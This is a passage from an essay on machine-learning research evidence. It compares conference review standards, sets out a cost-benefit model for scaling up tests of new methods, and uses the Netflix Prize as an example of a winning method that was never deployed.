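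A concept-and-feasibility paper presents a highly original idea that is too broad for one paper to validate. NeurIPS gives the example of a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new type of neural network. It reports promising results on tasks based on MNIST and was not meant to explore everything the design could do. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes such papers as having "preliminary results", while the reviewer guidelines require strong support for the claims. A paper can fit both descriptions by testing only part of the idea but testing that part well. Capsule networks have not replaced the standard architectures in practice, but that doesn't show that publishing the paper was a mistake.

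The bar for negative results is also high. Authors must analyse the failure, and the result must matter and contradict a common belief. A method that worked on a proxy and then failed at full size would rarely meet this standard, since most readers expect such failures. But anyone who wants to know how often methods transfer needs a record of these ordinary failures too. TMLR may be a better place for them, because it welcomes reproducibility studies that draw practical lessons.

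ICML, another large conference, has no separate types in its 2026 reviewer instructions. It tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact and to consider whether a modest or specialised improvement could be useful in practice.

| | TMLR | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the method be new? | No | No, new insight into existing methods counts | No, new insight into existing methods counts |
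| Limited experiments | Acceptable if the claims are equally limited | A typical weakness of borderline papers, which reviewers may score either way | A typical weakness of papers that reviewers weakly accept |
| Importance of the result | Not required, and editors recognise it separately with certificates | Part of the score | Part of the score |

None of the three sets a minimum number of datasets. NeurIPS also tries to limit requests for more experiments by asking reviewers to explain what question a new experiment would answer and to remember that the authors may not have the computing power to run it. In its handbook, NeurIPS reminds area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first and that not every paper needs extensive experiments.

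NeurIPS also requires authors to state in a checklist whether their main claims match their results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. They should say if they used only a few datasets or runs, and discuss how the method's computing needs grow with the size of the dataset. Answering "no" to an item is generally not a reason for rejection, although reviewers will look badly on a "no" about the claims. ICML's 2024 paper guidelines included almost the same question about claims.

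Reviewers don't always follow these written standards. Herrmann and colleagues quote a 2022 complaint that reviewers often ask for a better application or a theoretical justification when a paper is purely experimental. NeurIPS and ICML have since written broader criteria, but that doesn't show that reviews have changed.

### Stating where a result should hold

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a more detailed checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. It is for scientific studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence about the world. It is not intended for papers that mainly develop new methods, though the researchers note that parts of it could be valuable there too.

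Several of its items concern generalisation. Authors name the population the claim is about, explain why their data represent it, and show that they compared against appropriate baselines. They give evidence of external validity, which can be a test on data from a different source or an argument based on earlier studies and the similarity of the settings. They also list the contexts where they do not expect the findings to hold.

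Kapoor and colleagues separate three kinds of claim, because each needs different evidence:

- *A pattern in the world.* One study found that the median active sender of US political campaign emails used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them during the 2020 election cycle. The finding generalises if the frequency is similar in other elections.
- *A trained model.* Another team built a model to forecast flu cases in a city. The claim generalises if the same model is about as accurate in other years.
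- *A learning algorithm.* A third team developed an algorithm that assigns refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Tests on past data from the United States and Switzerland suggested employment gains of roughly 40 to 70%. The claim is that the approach would help elsewhere, not that anyone could reuse the same trained model.

Most claims about methods are of the third kind. A digit classifier trained with a new optimizer will fail on handwritten letters, but that isn't evidence against the optimizer, which might still train a letter classifier faster than Adam.

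Papers about methods would benefit most from copying the item on where findings should not hold. For example, a paper on Muon could now list ResNet-50 and sequences of 32,000 tokens, since AdamW did slightly better on both. Such a list takes a few sentences and could save other teams an expensive test.

Completing a checklist does not make a claim true. Kapoor and colleagues consider feedback a better test than a checklist when a company can see whether its model's predictions are correct.

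### Whether a larger test is worth its cost

A team that wants to try a method at larger scale doesn't need to believe that it will work. Suppose the test is decisive, meaning that it always gives the right answer, and the team adopts the method only if it passes. Then

net value of the test = p × G − C

where p is the probability that the method works in the target, G is what it would be worth there, and C is the cost of the test.

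Suppose G is $1 million and C is $100,000. Under the earlier assumptions about base rates and errors, a method that passes one proxy has a 23% chance of being good.

| Chance that the method works | Expected gain | Cost of the test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | $230,000 | $100,000 | +$130,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

The test is worth running if the probability that the method works is above C/G, which is 10% here. It is worth running at 23%, even though there is a 77% chance it will show that the method doesn't work, but not at 5%.

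Running a smaller test first may make the 5% case worthwhile. Suppose a $10,000 test passes 80% of good methods and 10% of bad ones. The method has a 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5% chance of passing, and if it passes, it has about a 30% chance of being good. The team pays for the decisive test only after a pass, so the expected cost of both tests is $10,000 + 0.135 × $100,000 = $23,500. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × $1 million = $40,000, so the expected net value is $16,500. This is why starting with small tests and gradually increasing their size works well for ideas with poor odds.

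The result is also sensitive to the gain G, which teams tend to overestimate because selected results look better than they are and some gains shrink with scale. If the real gain is $500,000, the test at 23% is worth only $15,000.

G also depends on who would use the method. A method that cuts training costs by 10% is worth $1 million to a company that spends $10 million on training, but only $10,000 to a university group that spends $100,000. The group should not pay $100,000 to test it, even if success were certain. But other people might benefit from the result, which is a reason for a public funder or a larger laboratory to run the test.

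Sometimes a team should adopt a method without testing it. If adopting a bad method loses L, immediate adoption is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L. With the same 23% chance and a gain of $1 million, a decisive test is better only if L is more than about $130,000. (This matches the net value of the test only by coincidence.) L is small for a new prompt, because a company can go back to the old one the same day, but larger for the choice of optimizer in a training run that has taken months, because that can't easily be undone.

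Real tests also make mistakes. If the $100,000 test passes only 80% of good methods and lets through 10% of bad ones, and each bad one costs $200,000, the net value at 23% is

0.23 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 − 0.77 × 0.1 × $200,000 − $100,000 = $68,600

This is about half the value of a decisive test. A team should therefore include a well-tuned baseline at the larger size, despite the added cost, because the test may not give a reliable answer without one.

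### Costs that the proxy leaves out

Small experiments usually measure a method's benefits much better than its drawbacks. Four kinds of drawback matter most when a team decides whether to adopt the method.

*Implementation* takes skilled people. Moonshot AI had to add weight decay to the Muon optimizer and rescale its updates before it suited large language models. Some methods also need access or expertise that the user lacks. Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for explaining a model's behaviour require its weights, which companies often keep private. Users also need specialised software and a deep understanding of the model, so people outside the field rarely adopt these methods, especially when a simpler alternative is available.

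A method that needs fewer steps or tokens can still take longer to train if each step is slower. In Lingle's code, a Muon step took about 16% longer than an AdamW step. With that overhead, a method that needs 10% fewer steps takes 0.90 × 1.16 = 1.044 times as long as the baseline, or 4.4% longer. The overhead depends on the hardware and the code, so a team has to measure it on its own system.

*Stability* often becomes a problem only at scale. HybridNorm improved accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters but failed with all three seeds at 3 billion. A crash late in a large run can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips, compared with a few hours for a small model.

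*Interaction with other parts* can remove a gain or turn it into a loss. A paper's baseline is usually simpler than the system a company already runs, and that system may include another method that solves the same problem. Even the agents' best recipe in the NanoGPT speedrun included components that made it slower.

The team should subtract these costs from G before deciding whether to run the test. Suppose building the method into the company's system would cost $250,000 and maintaining it would cost $150,000. The gain falls from $1 million to $600,000, the break-even probability rises to 17%, and the value of a decisive test at a probability of 23% falls from $130,000 to $38,000.

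### The Netflix Prize

The best-known example of a winning method that a company did not adopt is from the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. More than 50,000 people took part. The score was the *root mean squared error* (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

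*Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that if a system predicts three stars and the customer gives four, the error on that film is one star. In July 2009 the winning team reached an RMSE of 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement, which implies that Cinematch's RMSE was about 0.95. The typical error therefore fell by about a tenth of a star.

Netflix never put the winning system into use. FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company's explanation that it tested some of the new methods on stored data, and the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of deploying them. Its work on recommendations had also moved on by then.

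According to Netflix, the contest did produce something useful, though people sometimes tell the story as if it hadn't. Netflix deployed two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest after its engineers had reworked them. The originals could not adapt as customers added new ratings, and they could handle only 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion. Both algorithms were still part of the recommendation system when Netflix published its account.

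The 10.06% improvement was measured against Cinematch, but by then Netflix had deployed two of the contest's good algorithms, so a new method had to beat a system that included them. Contestants had improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, and the remaining 1.5 percentage points or so reduced the typical error by only about 0.015 stars.

Grosse cites Netflix as a case where the best algorithm changed between the benchmark and practical use. The company's account only partly supports this. The number of ratings changed, which changed the engineering needed, but Netflix still measured a gain in accuracy from the later methods and decided it was too small to justify the effort. Netflix did not publish how large the gain was or how much engineering the methods needed, so outsiders can't check the decision.

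The error score was also a proxy outcome. Customers want a good film to watch, and that depends mainly on the order in which the system ranks films. Adding half a star to every prediction would change the RMSE but not the ranking. RMSE was a reasonable choice because a contest needs one score that everyone can compute, but a company that adopts the winner has to check what the change does for its customers.

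### How much evidence should a paper need?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a new method needs before publication. Some think it should succeed on many benchmarks before its authors claim anything. Others think this standard favours rich laboratories and causes good ideas to be abandoned early.

Herrmann and colleagues make the best argument for high standards. They worry about unrepresentative datasets, authors who know their own method best, and overfitting to a single benchmark design. Such overfitting makes a good score on that benchmark a poor guide to performance on other datasets.

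Weak evidence also does harm outside the research community. They quote a review of medical prediction models that found the advertised advantages of machine learning had "not yet materialised into patient benefit", and they fear a backlash against using machine learning in practice. However, they do not ask every paper to meet the highest standard, and they regard exploratory studies as equally valid as long as nobody presents them as confirmation.

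The argument against a general requirement is partly about money. A careful comparison of two optimizers can take 100 runs, so repeating it on 20 benchmarks takes 2,000. If the models are digit classifiers that train in 50 seconds, those runs take about 28 hours on one chip. Models like those in the audit by Zhao and colleagues take 128 chip-hours per run, so 2,000 runs would take 256,000 chip-hours, or about $500,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Few university groups could pay that to find out whether an early idea is promising.

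Testing on more benchmarks can also weaken the experiments. Grosse observed in 2014 that, on the hardest benchmarks, researchers typically compared their final score with published numbers from completely different systems, which made it hard to tell where an improvement came from. A group with a fixed budget may learn more from one careful comparison than from 20 hasty ones.

Research on a single application also has advantages. An application with real users has a definite goal and existing methods to beat, and its users can sometimes report whether the new system helps them. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical demonstrations test a method more strictly, because they provide evidence that a finding reflects real model behaviour and not an artefact of the analysis. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind recommended proxy tasks with measurable results for similar reasons. Reviewers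 may still dismiss application work as "merely engineering".

One application cannot show that a method works in general. A paper is more useful if it explains which features of the application made the method work, because readers can then check whether their own problems share those features. For example, a paper on climate data might show that a method helps because it accounts for the shape of the globe. Researchers who work on ocean currents would then have reason to try the method, and those who work on text would know that it may not help them.

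Much of the disagreement disappears if the evidence has to match the claim, as TMLR requires. Results on one application are enough to support a claim about that application, but a claim about most tasks needs results on many. Authors still have a reason to exaggerate, because conferences reward importance and a narrow claim sounds less important. TMLR reduces this pressure by judging correctness first and recognising importance separately. The disadvantage is that readers have to decide which of its many sound but modest papers matter to them.

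When deciding whether to publish a paper, checking that its evidence supports its claims is a better rule than requiring a fixed number of benchmarks. Requiring many benchmarks makes more sense when a paper recommends a new default for everyone, since other people will face the consequences if it is wrong.

### Questions for a reader

These questions help a reader decide whether to believe a paper's result, test the method further or use it:

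1. Which models, data and tasks does the claim cover? If the abstract is broader than the experiments, judge only the narrower claim.
2. Did the baseline get as much tuning as the method, and is it as good as the system the reader already has?
3. Is the gain larger than the variation between seeds, after allowing for every variant the authors tried?
4. What causes the gain, and is the same cause likely to operate in the reader's setting?
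5. Has anyone tested the method closer to that setting, and did the gain shrink?
6. What does it cost in time, memory, engineering and failed runs?
7. Where does it fail? If the paper reports no failures, the authors may not have looked for any.
8. How much would a test on the reader's own problem cost, and could its result change the decision? If not, the test isn't worth running.
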